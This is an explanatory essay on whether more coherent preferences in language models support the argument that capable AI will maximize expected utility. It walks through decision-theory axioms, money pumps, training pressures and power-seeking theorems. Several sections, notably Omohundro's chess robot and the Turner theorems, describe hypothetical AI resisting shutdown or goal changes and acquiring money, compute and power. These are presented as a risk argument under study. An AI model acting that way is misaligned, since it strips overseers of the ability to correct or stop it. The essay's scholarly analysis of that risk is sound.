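# Does rising preference coherence in language models support the expected-utility-maximizer argument for AI risk?

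## The risk argument and the new evidence offered for it

The coherence argument in AI safety research concerns how very capable artificial agents will behave. If an agent's preferences contradict one another, someone can lead it into a sure loss through a series of trades that each look good to it. Capable agents will avoid such losses, the reasoning goes, and an agent that avoids all of them behaves as though it maximized expected utility, the average value it places on an action's possible results, weighted by their probability. Some researchers find this alarming because an agent that maximizes almost anything has reasons to gather power and resist shutdown.

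For most of its history, the argument was about machines that nobody had built. In 2025 researchers began to publish measurements of how consistently large language models choose between pairs of described outcomes. More capable models chose more consistently, and some people took this as a sign that the argument's predictions were starting to come true. Others reply that answering a questionnaire consistently falls far short of having goals.

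### Preferences, utilities and gambles

The vocabulary comes from decision theory, and one example illustrates most of it. Ana can spend a free evening at a concert, at a film, or at home. She prefers the concert to the film if she would pick the concert when she had to choose between them. Her preferences are complete if, for each pair of options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, when she prefers the concert to the film and the film to home, she also prefers the concert to home. If she instead prefers home to the concert, she has a preference cycle, and whichever option she picks, she prefers another.

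When her preferences are complete and transitive, an observer can represent them with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes she prefers. For example, the observer could assign 10 to the concert, 6 to the film, and 0 to staying home. Assigning 10, 1, and 0 would work equally well, because only the order matters when every outcome is certain. No utility function can represent the cycle, because the concert's number would have to be higher than the film's, the film's higher than home's, and home's higher than the concert's.

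The spacing between utilities starts to matter when outcomes are uncertain. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. If the concert has nearly sold out, queuing for a ticket is a lottery in which Ana either goes to the concert or spends the evening at home. The expected utility of queuing is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. With a 50 percent chance of a ticket, that is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is less than the film's 6. With a 70 percent chance it is 7, so queuing is better. The break-even point is 60 percent. The film's 6 therefore means only that Ana finds the film exactly as good as a 60 percent chance of the concert and a 40 percent chance of staying home.

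An expected-utility maximizer always takes the action with the highest probability-weighted utility. Ana could fail to do this even if her preferences among the three evenings contain no cycle. Suppose she would rather queue at a 60 percent chance than see the film, but would rather see the film than queue at 70 percent. No utilities for the three evenings fit both choices. Coherence is therefore the degree to which a set of preferences is complete, transitive and, for gambles, consistent with expected utility. It doesn't limit what someone prefers. There are six ways to rank three evenings without ties, and a person who likes home best and the concert least is just as coherent as Ana.

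### The argument in four steps

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro first set out the argument in full in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, later developed the part about self-defeating choices. His *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) explains that part for readers without a mathematical background. Their combined reasoning has four steps.

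1. Capable agents stop making exploitable choices. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from the year before, describes exploitation as a loss of resources that brings the agent nothing it values in return. In an economy, competitors look for such weaknesses and take money from whoever has them. In nature, rival species do something similar, and selection weeds the weakness out. Both pressures work only on flaws that somebody is already exploiting. A machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would go further, Omohundro argued, and remove flaws that nobody had yet found, as long as the repair was not too expensive.

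2. An observer can then describe these agents as maximizing expected utility. The bridge from step 1 is a group of mathematical results about which preferences leave an agent open to a sure loss. The conclusion is weaker than it may sound. As Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out, it requires only that the agent act *as if* it had a utility function and calculated with it, whatever goes on inside. Yudkowsky hedges further: perfect coherence is usually too expensive to compute, so his claim is about how an advanced machine would look, at least approximately, to people unable to catch it going in circles.

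3. The utility concerns states of the world, and the agent acts on it across situations. A chess-playing robot of this kind values games won. It values them at the board, and it still values them when it has access to a bank account or when an engineer is reaching for its plug.

4. Most such utilities give reasons to gain power and resist correction. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, works this through for a robot that wants only to win as many chess games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to stop whoever would unplug it. If someone altered its utility function so that it also cared about checkers, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to block the change. Extra computing power and money would improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire both. Hardly any of this depends on chess. Omohundro calls these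 tendencies "drives" and expects them in almost any advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract them, for instance by writing concern for people into the utility function.

The last step of the argument comes from *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run course of AI. The paper argues that systems that pursue goals very competently will probably be better than people at getting what they aim for, so any mismatch between their goals and ours is a serious risk.

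Much of the argument depends on step 3, which does not follow from the first two steps. An agent whose utility ranks only the quality of its current answer could be perfectly coherent and still have no reason to avoid being switched off, because nothing that happens after the answer affects its utility. Bales allows for this problem with a separate premise, that knowing an AI behaves as if it maximized expected utility must also help us predict what it will do. Omohundro hardly faced the problem, because he began his lecture by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by acting in the world. That definition is reasonable for a chess robot, because somebody gave it the goal. It is harder to apply to language models, because their developers train them to predict text and then adjust them to give answers that people approve of. Neither stage obviously gives a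 model a goal about the world, so we need evidence to determine whether it has one.

### The 2025 claim and the reply

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that the preferences they elicited from language models grow more coherent as the models grow more capable. They concluded that value systems, in a meaningful sense, have already emerged in these models.

The Center for AI Safety, where most of the study's authors worked, suggested in its *AI Safety Newsletter #48* that if today's models already have structured preferences, more advanced ones may become more strongly goal-directed. They would then reliably act to bring about certain states of the world, across different situations and despite obstacles. This claim is the same as step 3, or nearly the same.

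Critics reply that answers to hypothetical comparisons are not goals. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models do better work for the sake of outcomes they pick. They concluded that coherent choices are no evidence that the preferences affect behavior in other contexts.

Economists distinguish *revealed* preferences, which they infer from what people choose, from *stated* preferences, which they collect by asking. A shopper who tells an interviewer that she prefers fair-trade coffee and then buys the cheapest jar has stated one preference and revealed another. Mazeika and colleagues worked mainly with stated preferences. They used forced-choice questions, in which the model reads descriptions of two states of the world and must answer A or B to show which it would prefer. The option it picks is its elicited preference, and neither state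 comes about as a result.

Bales instead takes the preferences in step 2 to be dispositions, meaning facts about which option an agent would choose if it really had the choice. An agent can lose money only through real choices, so a study of stated preferences needs further reason to think that the answers reflect these dispositions. For people, researchers have partial support for this, because they have compared answers on some standard questionnaires with behavior in strategic games. According to *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), that validation comes only from human experiments and should not be assumed to carry over to language models.

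The important test is whether the ranking a model gives on a questionnaire also shows up when its output can affect which outcome comes about, or when the model at least has grounds to believe it can. One might object that a language model only ever produces text, so a questionnaire answer is as much an action as a line of computer code. That is partly right, but the code may run and have effects, while choosing to save a painting from an imaginary fire has no effect on any painting.

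The inconsistencies that remain can be read in two ways. Suppose researchers put Ana's choice to a model a hundred times, in varying words and settings, and it picks the concert eighty times and the film twenty. On the *noise reading*, the model has one ordering of outcomes, and its inconsistencies are random error around it. On the *context-bound orderings reading*, it has several orderings, each consistent in itself, and the context or a hidden draw determines which one produces the answer. The difference matters because step 3 requires an ordering that still applies when the situation changes.

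### When a finding supports a hypothesis

People on both sides of this debate say that evidence "supports" a view, which can mean little more than that the evidence is compatible with it. By a stricter test, evidence favors a hypothesis over a rival only if the evidence is more probable under the hypothesis than under the rival. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal the odds before multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

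The strength of the 2025 inference then depends on which rival explanation it is compared with. The hardest one for it to rule out is that a more capable model understands the questions better and answers them more consistently. A weak model may lose track of which option was which, misread a quantity, or misunderstand what a 30 percent chance means. A stronger model makes fewer of these mistakes, so its answers would become more coherent even if it had no goals.

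The effect on preference cycles is easy to calculate. Suppose a model has learned some ranking of three outcomes, which may be nothing more than what most people in its training text call better. Each of its three pairwise answers agrees with that ranking with probability *p*, independently of the other two. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. In one, only the comparison of best with worst is wrong, which has probability *p*²(1 − *p*). In the other, only that comparison is right, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)². The total probability of a cycle is therefore *p*(1 − *p*). A model that answers by coin flip produces cycles in 25 percent of triples. The rate falls to 9 percent at *p* = 0.9 and about 1 percent at *p* = 0.99, although only the reliability of the answers has changed.

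In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found that models with time to reason are less incoherent than models with their thinking disabled. Extra time plausibly helps a model work through a question, but it is harder to see how it would give the model new goals. The result is only mild evidence for the steadier-answering hypothesis, because an agent with firm goals would also answer more consistently after some thought. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar also dispute the 2025 finding, since coherence in their tests did not appear to come from underlying capability.

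If we accept for now that coherence rises with capability, we can illustrate the strength of this evidence with numbers, though no study has measured them. Suppose the finding has a probability of 0.9 if more capable models are acquiring goals that guide their actions. The first hypothesis to compare is that models of every size answer at random, which might give the finding a probability of 0.1. The likelihood ratio is then 9, so someone who began with 20 percent on goals and 80 percent on random answers should move to about 69 percent on goals.

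If the alternative to goals is steadier answering rather than random answering, rising coherence is nearly as likely under it as under goals, say 0.8 compared with 0.9. The ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, and the same person's probability for goals rises from 20 percent to about 22 percent. The same finding is therefore strong evidence against random answering but barely favors goals over steadier answering.

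A test would be more informative if those two hypotheses predicted different results. Suppose that a model with goals would visibly work harder for outcomes it ranks higher with probability 0.7, and that a model that merely gives steady answers would appear to do so with probability 0.1. Seeing the extra effort would multiply the odds that the model has goals by 7, raising the probability from 22 percent to about 66 percent. Not seeing it would multiply the odds by 0.3 / 0.9, or one third, lowering the probability to about 9 percent. The 0.7 is open to dispute, and anyone who suspects that a model with goals would see through the experiment, or couldn't do better work even if it wanted to, will choose a lower figure. Either result would then be weaker evidence.

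## What the exploitation arguments prove

Steps 1 and 2 of the risk argument start from the losses that inconsistent choices cause and conclude that a capable agent will look like an expected-utility maximizer. This inference usually relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and on a family of imagined trades that philosophers use to try to show that agents who don't fit the theorem lose money.

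### The theorem and its four axioms

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one result. An observer can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms. Two of them, *completeness* and *transitivity*, are familiar from Ana's evenings. They now apply to lotteries, and transitivity covers indifference as well as preference. The other two are new:

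- *Independence*: if the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, it also prefers a gamble that yields X with probability *p* and Z otherwise to a gamble that yields Y with probability *p* and Z otherwise. This holds for every Z and for every *p* strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

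Ana had a break-even point, 60 percent, because her preferences satisfied continuity. If she refused to queue whenever there was any risk of ending up at home, however small, the film's utility would have to be as high as the concert's, even though she prefers the concert.

This is a representation theorem. It shows what follows if the axioms hold, but gives no reason to think that any agent satisfies them. The converse also holds, so an agent that violates even one axiom is not an expected-utility maximizer. Anyone who uses the theorem to predict how AI will behave therefore needs a separate reason to expect all four axioms to hold. The reason usually offered is the threat of exploitation.

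### Pumping money out of a cycle

Cyclic preferences are the easiest to exploit. In an example from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose it has an apple and $10, and will pay $1 to swap its fruit for one it prefers. A trader offers it a quince for the apple and $1, then a pear for the quince and $1, then an apple for the pear and $1. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with an apple and $7. After two more rounds, it has an apple and $1.

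An agent can avoid the sure loss in this version by thinking ahead, so Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, requires a money pump to work on agents who know in advance what decisions they face. If our agent knows that exactly three offers are coming, it can reason backward. If it took the pear, it would then take the apple too, so its choice at the second offer is between its quince and an apple. It prefers the quince, so it keeps it and avoids the sure loss.

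But a different set of offers exploits the foresighted agent too. It again holds an apple, and the trader announces three offers in advance. The agent can pay $1 to end all trading and keep the apple. If it declines, it can swap the apple for a pear and stop. If it declines that, it can swap the apple for a quince. The agent knows it would accept the quince, so it would take the pear first, because it prefers a pear to a quince. It therefore pays the dollar, because it prefers an apple to a pear even at that price. Yet it could have kept both the apple and the dollar by refusing all three offers.

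### Independence and continuity

The argument for independence requires gambles. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. These preferences violate independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with a 25 percent chance of getting to play.

The agent now holds a ticket with a 25 percent chance of reaching a second round, where it can either play for $4,000 at 80 percent or swap the ticket for a certain $3,000. The agent knows it would swap, so before the first round its ticket amounts to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. A trader offers to remove the swap option for $1. The agent pays because it prefers the resulting 20 percent chance of $4,000. It could have had the same chance for free by not swapping.

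This pump works only if the agent cannot stick to a plan. An agent that decides at the start not to swap, and then doesn't, keeps its dollar and still violates independence. Some philosophers think it is irrational to stick to a plan one no longer likes. Even if they are right, someone might build a machine that sticks to its plans anyway.

Continuity is even harder to defend with an exploitation argument. Bales argues that nobody has found a real one. The closest candidate involves an agent so averse to some bad outcome that it would pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of it, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01 percent risk or any smaller one. That may be odd, but the agent gets a reduction in risk that it wants, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss. Bales suggests that we could drop the axiom or keep it as a simplifying assumption. Dropping it barely weakens the risk argument, because an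 agent could violate continuity and still pursue goals in much the way that worries people.

### An agent with gaps in its preferences

The exploitation argument runs into serious trouble with the completeness axiom. An agent that faces two options has to do something, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that it can still lack a preference between them, in two different ways. It may be indifferent, in which case any small improvement to one option makes it prefer that option. For example, an agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer one if a dollar is added to it. Or the agent may have a *preferential gap*, which a small improvement doesn't close. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album probably still can't choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Completeness allows indifference but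 rules out preferential gaps.

Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg and one dollar less, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A, and a trader offers B in exchange. The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept. The trader then offers A-minus for B, and the agent may accept for the same reason. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

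Unlike the owner of the apple, this agent had no preference in favor of either trade. It can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it may keep B but may not take A-minus. It ends up with the egg or the album, and avoids a sure loss without having to form a preference between them.

Thornley proves that this policy never forces the agent to act against its own preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent passes up A in order to choose later between B and C. With foresight, it does this only if at least one of the two is not worse than A. The policy could force it to act against its preferences only by ruling out B as worse than A when C is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also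 be worse than A, and the agent would not have passed up A.

Thornley also reviewed the theorems that AI safety writers had cited in support of the coherence argument, and found that none of them implies that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk a sure loss. Several, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, are representation theorems, which don't concern sure losses. Dutch book arguments do concern them, since a Dutch book is a set of bets that loses whatever happens, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences may escape those too.

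The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that every theorem has assumptions, and that people describing one in English rarely list them all. He offered a small theorem about an agent that has a price for moving from any situation to any other, and that never pays a positive total over a closed loop of moves. If the agent would pay to move from the first situation to the second and from the second to the third, then someone would have to pay it to move from the third back to the first. Otherwise those three moves would be a money pump. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it excludes only cycles. It also assumes that the agent has a price for every move, so its preferences can have no gaps.

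By the end of the exchange, they agreed on nearly everything except how to describe the mistake. Shah thinks coherence theorems alone cannot support the case for AI risk. Someone must also argue that AI will be goal-directed, and he thinks there are plausible arguments for this that don't involve money pumps.

### Do the gaps fill themselves in?

John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a more substantial reply in *Why Not Subagents* (2023). They argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences could do better by its own standards if it filled them, so a capable agent will tend to do so. In their example, John and David share a pizza and accept a replacement only if both like it better. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least of the three toppings and David likes it most. John vetoes any swap to anchovy and David vetoes any swap away from it, so as a pair they have a gap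 between anchovy and each of the other toppings.

John and David can improve on this with a contract under which each sometimes gives up his veto. Suppose that without it they eat mushroom on 30 evenings out of 100, anchovy on 40 and pepperoni on 30. If each gives way on ten evenings, they can eat mushroom on 20, anchovy on 40 and pepperoni on 40. Pepperoni has then replaced mushroom on ten evenings, which both prefer. A single agent with the same gaps in its preferences could benefit in the same way by committing itself in advance or modifying its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell argue that this incentive persists until a utility function describes the agent.

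Thornley replies in the comments that John and David miss out on pepperoni only because they judge each swap in isolation. An agent that looks ahead can refuse any sequence of trades when a better one is available, and choose freely among the rest. If it sees that anchovy leads to pepperoni, it won't keep its mushroom pizza, so it gains nothing from the contract. An agent that doesn't look ahead never notices what it missed, so it has no reason to change.

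In the remaining case, something with foresight shapes an agent that lacks it. Wentworth and Lorell mention a designer, evolution, and stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training. Thornley grants that training may make complete preferences hard to avoid, but he shows that filling a preference gap doesn't always help. Suppose an agent chooses A over B with probability *p*. Half the time, choosing A means missing a later chance at something better than A, and half the time, choosing B means missing something better than B. The agent misses out with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is. Fixing the choice in advance helps only if one of these situations is more common than the other, though in real training one usually would be.

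Wentworth also objected that real agents rarely know which trades are coming. Thornley replied that they can treat uncertain future trades as lotteries. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen developed a formal version of the defense. He proved that agents with preference gaps that choose among whole plans, including under uncertainty, need not follow a plan that is worse by their own standards.

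Wentworth was unconvinced that this made a practical difference. He argued in reply to Petersen that once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as though its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that an agent that picks B today from a menu of A, a slightly better version of A, and B might pick the better A tomorrow, so inferring a fixed preference from today's choice could give a wrong prediction. Both points seem right. The agent may be indistinguishable from an expected-utility maximizer while it carries out a single plan, but not necessarily when its choices are compared across fresh starts.

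The argument against cyclic preferences holds up well, provided that a trader is there to exploit them and the agent can't commit to a plan. It doesn't show that the agent must maximize expected utility, because avoiding sure losses doesn't require complete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell are still right that gaps in an agent's preferences may not last. Thornley himself calls it a serious limitation that the agent has no evident reason to keep these gaps, since it wouldn't object to the choices it would make once they were filled.

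### Is avoiding exploitation worth the cost?

Bales doubts that removing every inconsistency in their preferences would be worth it, even for the self-improving machines that Omohundro had in mind. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X, even though each member's own ranking is consistent.

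Bales argues that the benefits of consistency are smaller than they look, because an inconsistency does harm only when someone knows about it and can exploit it. Anyone set on exploiting an AI could also lie to it, threaten it, or know more about the stock market. Effort spent removing inconsistencies could instead go into learning about the stock market, and fully consistent choice over a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable. He concludes that capable systems will plausibly not avoid all exploitation. At most, pressure to avoid exploitation will push them toward consistency, mainly in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk.

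AI Impacts lists four conditions for such pressure to change an agent from within. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to care, treat the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to alter its preferences. A similar change could happen if an outsider with power over the agent, such as its developer, met these conditions instead.

### Does training punish inconsistent choices?

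Language models don't ordinarily rewrite their own parameters, so the pressure toward coherent preferences has to come mainly from training. An inconsistent choice must lead to a loss, and the loss must change the model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a model making cyclic choices on someone's behalf would let a counterparty drain that person's wealth. That loss wouldn't change the model unless a developer trained it on the failure.

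Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text by many authors, supplies no such feedback. The objective penalizes low probability on the actual next word but never compares two of the model's answers. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves that even a perfect predictor can therefore be exploitable. Suppose one author asserts a claim, another denies it, each writes half the text, and style identifies the author 80 percent of the time. The perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in one style and 0.2 in the other. A bettor who sells the model a bet on the claim at 0.8 and buys the same bet back at 0.2 earns 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. A larger model would not help, because the predictions are already perfect.

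That proof concerns beliefs, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee coherent preferences either. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each wrote a third of the text. Alice ranks X first, Y second and Z third, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. A perfect predictor of their choices would pick X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each with probability two thirds. Prediction therefore yields coherent preferences only to the extent that the writers' preferences are compatible.

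Beliefs are under indirect pressure to be coherent, because they can be wrong. Replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones reduces their squared error whatever happens, so training for accuracy should also favor coherence. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities about stock returns and calculated the profit that a bettor could guarantee against each. The profit ranged from about 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to have more accurate ones, which is consistent with accuracy training favoring coherence. But irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the guaranteed profit tenfold. Preferences lack this indirect pressure from accuracy, because no fact about the world makes it correct to prefer an apple to a pear.

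Language models go through preference training after pretraining. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to score answers as the raters would, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. This favors a kind of consistency, because a list of scores can't contain a cycle, but the scores apply to the answers, not to the outcomes the answers describe. A model could choose an apple over a pear in one conversation, a pear over a quince in another, and a quince over an apple in a third, without any penalty for the combination. Where raters share a view, for instance that lives matter more than property, the model will learn stable answers because each one scores well by itself.

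Reinforcement learning on long agentic tasks comes closest to the conditions the argument requires. The model takes many actions, such as editing and testing a program, and its reward depends on the result. A model that rewrites a function, changes it back, and rewrites it again may run out of time and fail, and training then makes that behavior less likely. If the task involves bargaining with an opponent who looks for weaknesses, the feedback is almost exactly what Omohundro described. This is also the case Thornley left open, because training rewards the outcome of a whole sequence even if the model considers only its next step.

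But this pressure applies only to choices that affect the reward. Training on software tasks gives a model reason to be consistent about programs, but little reason to be consistent about whether it would rather save a painting or a forest. Researchers could test a model's preferences before and after such training, including some that mattered to the tasks and some that didn't. If the exploitation argument is right, coherence should increase more among the preferences that mattered.

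Training models directly against exploitation does seem to make them harder to exploit. Dragonevskiy trained models of at most 7 billion parameters against an adversary that bet on contradictions between a claim and its negation, and the adversary's guaranteed profit fell by two orders of magnitude. In half of the first runs, however, the models achieved this by giving uninformative answers, which he fixed by adding a term that rewarded accuracy. Because the models were small and the bets concerned beliefs, the result is weak evidence about how a frontier model would come to rank outcomes.

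Exploitation therefore probably explains little of the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues reported in 23 models. They asked about states of the world that would have been at stake in few training tasks, and steadier answering could account for much of the rise in coherence. If so, the rise is weak evidence for step 1, because it appeared where exploitation, the proposed cause, was mostly absent.

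A defender of the risk argument would be right that the origin of coherent preferences doesn't matter for step 2 once a model has them. It does matter for step 3. Agents can be exploited when their actions are inconsistent, so an agent shaped by exploitation would act consistently, at least in situations where it stood to lose. A model that learned from text to give consistent answers may not act consistently.

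## Whether having a utility function means having goals

If an AI system's preferences satisfy all four axioms, an observer can write down a utility function for it. Rohin Shah argues that the observer can't predict anything about the system's behavior from this alone. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, so having one isn't the same as having a goal, and step 3 of the risk argument needs other support.

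### The twitching robot

Shah's example is a robot that does nothing but twitch. To keep the numbers small, let the robot either twitch (T) or lie still (S) in each second, and watch it for three seconds. It could produce eight different sequences, and it happens to produce T, S, T. Now define a utility function over complete histories, meaning records of everything that happens from start to finish:

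U(h) = 1 if h is the history that occurs, and U(h) = 0 for every other history.

The robot scored 1, the highest possible score, so it maximized U. If it had lain still for all three seconds, the observer would have assigned the 1 to that history instead, and the robot would have maximized the new function. The claim that the robot maximizes expected utility therefore fits all eight sequences equally well.

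The same construction works in an unpredictable world. The observer can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the robot always acts as it actually would in that situation, and 0 to every other history. The robot then gets a utility of 1 whatever happens by chance.

A money pump can't exploit such an agent either. The owner of the apple paid $3 to end up with the same apple, but it wasn't exploited if it wanted exactly that sequence of swaps. AI Impacts compares this to a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted the trip.

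This robot has no reason to guard its battery or to stop anyone from unplugging it, whereas a robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would. If this robot's battery dies after two seconds, U assigns the 1 to the history in which that happens.

Shah concluded only that the case for expecting goal-directed systems must rest on premises about how people build them, not that advanced AI will be harmless. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) judged him broadly correct but called the issue more complex than he had suggested.

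### Which utilities would be dangerous

The trivial utility function works because its outcomes are whole histories. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem leaves open what counts as an outcome. If the outcomes are states of the world, such as how much fruit and money the agent has at the end, the owner of the apple has again done badly by its own standards, because an apple and $7 is worse than an apple and $10, however it got there.

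But the theorem does not require an agent to rank only states, and people often care about how a state came about. A runner may value a medal she won more than the same medal received through a clerical error. If a state includes a complete record of the past, ranking states is the same as ranking histories. Coherence therefore constrains behavior only if outcomes are fairly coarse, described by a few features that many different histories share.

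Most utilities over coarse states are still not dangerous. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without trying to seize more of the computer's memory, because they rank board positions and consider only chess moves. A route planner ranks arrival times in the real world, but it only displays a route. A cleaning robot whose only goal is a clean floor by five o'clock would gain little from having money next year.

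The dangerous case is a system that ranks states of the world, including states far in the future, and uses that ranking to choose many kinds of action. In the discussion *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up* (VNM stands for von Neumann-Morgenstern), one participant proposes dropping the technical term and asking whether a mind cares about what will happen in the future, rather than whether it acts somewhat like a VNM agent.

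### Why most rewards favor staying on

Step 4 has a mathematical version for utilities over states. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studies how optimal agents behave in *Markov decision processes*. Such a process has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward over time as possible.

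For example, suppose a robot can switch itself off for good, or stay on and then enter either a left room or a right room, where it remains forever. We judge the robot by its long-run average reward, so only the final state matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states (off, left and right). Being off gets the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the robot does best by staying on. With 99 rooms and a different reward for each final state, staying on would be best in 99 percent of the assignments.

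Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by the reward an optimal agent could expect from its next step onward, averaged over many reward functions and scaled so that a longer future doesn't inflate it. Suppose each room and the off state get an independent random reward between 0 and 1. A robot that has switched itself off gets 1/2 on average. A robot that can still choose between two rooms gets the higher of their two rewards, which averages 2/3, so it has more power.

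The general result concerns environments with a certain symmetry, in which one choice leads to a copy of the options available after another choice, plus some extra ones. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) summarizes it this way: if any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, then under certain conditions at least half of the shuffled functions favor seeking power. That paper raises the fraction to three quarters for one toy environment, and suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

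"Most" here means most shuffled versions of a reward function, but developers don't choose rewards by shuffling. Someone who rewards a program for winning at chess wouldn't consider rewarding it for a random assortment of board positions. If training reliably gave systems a strong preference for stopping when told to, it would hardly matter that most other preferences favor carrying on. The theorem is also about optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave extending the theory to learned policies for future work. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) argues that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges.

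The result also depends on assigning reward to states. Suppose that after its first choice the robot presses a left or a right button. Either button opens a room if the robot is on and does nothing if it is off. If utility depends on the complete record of actions, there are four records to rank: off-left, off-right, on-left and on-right. A record that begins with switching off comes first in half of the possible rankings, so the tendency to stay on disappears. The twitching robot's utility also depends on its record of actions, so Turner's theorem doesn't conflict with Shah's argument. Together they show that the risk argument needs a reason to expect preferences over states.

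### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who wrote both of the AI Impacts pieces on coherence, thinks Shah's argument proves less than people think. She grants that a coherent agent could behave in any way. But pressure toward coherence can make some behavior more likely than others, which is all the risk argument requires.

Her second objection is that an agent's behavior can look coherent from outside even when the agent is internally incoherent. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening, so it now pays $6 for evening access that the $5 membership already covered. An observer could suppose that the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their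 money, and it weighs these differently from one offer to the next, then it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace also compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees.

She expects an agent that makes its preferences coherent to keep roughly the same preferences, with fewer conflicts between them. If it was undecided about whether to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will more likely settle on twelve than start to value some intricate sequence of trades. It will also waste less effort. A company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different priorities spends much of its effort undoing earlier work, and would get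 more done if it kept any one of them. So coherence should usually make an agent better at pursuing what it already roughly cared about, and rarely turn it into something like the twitching robot.

Grace is cautious about this argument because nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and people still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. The argument may not apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences.

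Shah accepted most of this in the comments on the AI Impacts post. He thinks the argument works if we start with an agent that cares about something and expect what it cares about to be fairly simple. But this assumes from the start that the agent has goals. Shah was disputing the claim that a superintelligent system must care about something merely because it is intelligent. He doubted that this held for expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, and thought it questionable at best that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about things.

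Grace then suggested distinguishing between *weakly* having goals, which means having some sort of drive toward something, at least sometimes, and *strongly* having goals, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. She and Shah agreed that coherence arguments give a reason to expect systems that weakly have goals to move toward strongly having them, though neither claimed to know how strong the effect is. This doesn't explain why an intelligent system would weakly have goals in the first place, which Shah considers one of the weaker steps in the case for AI risk.

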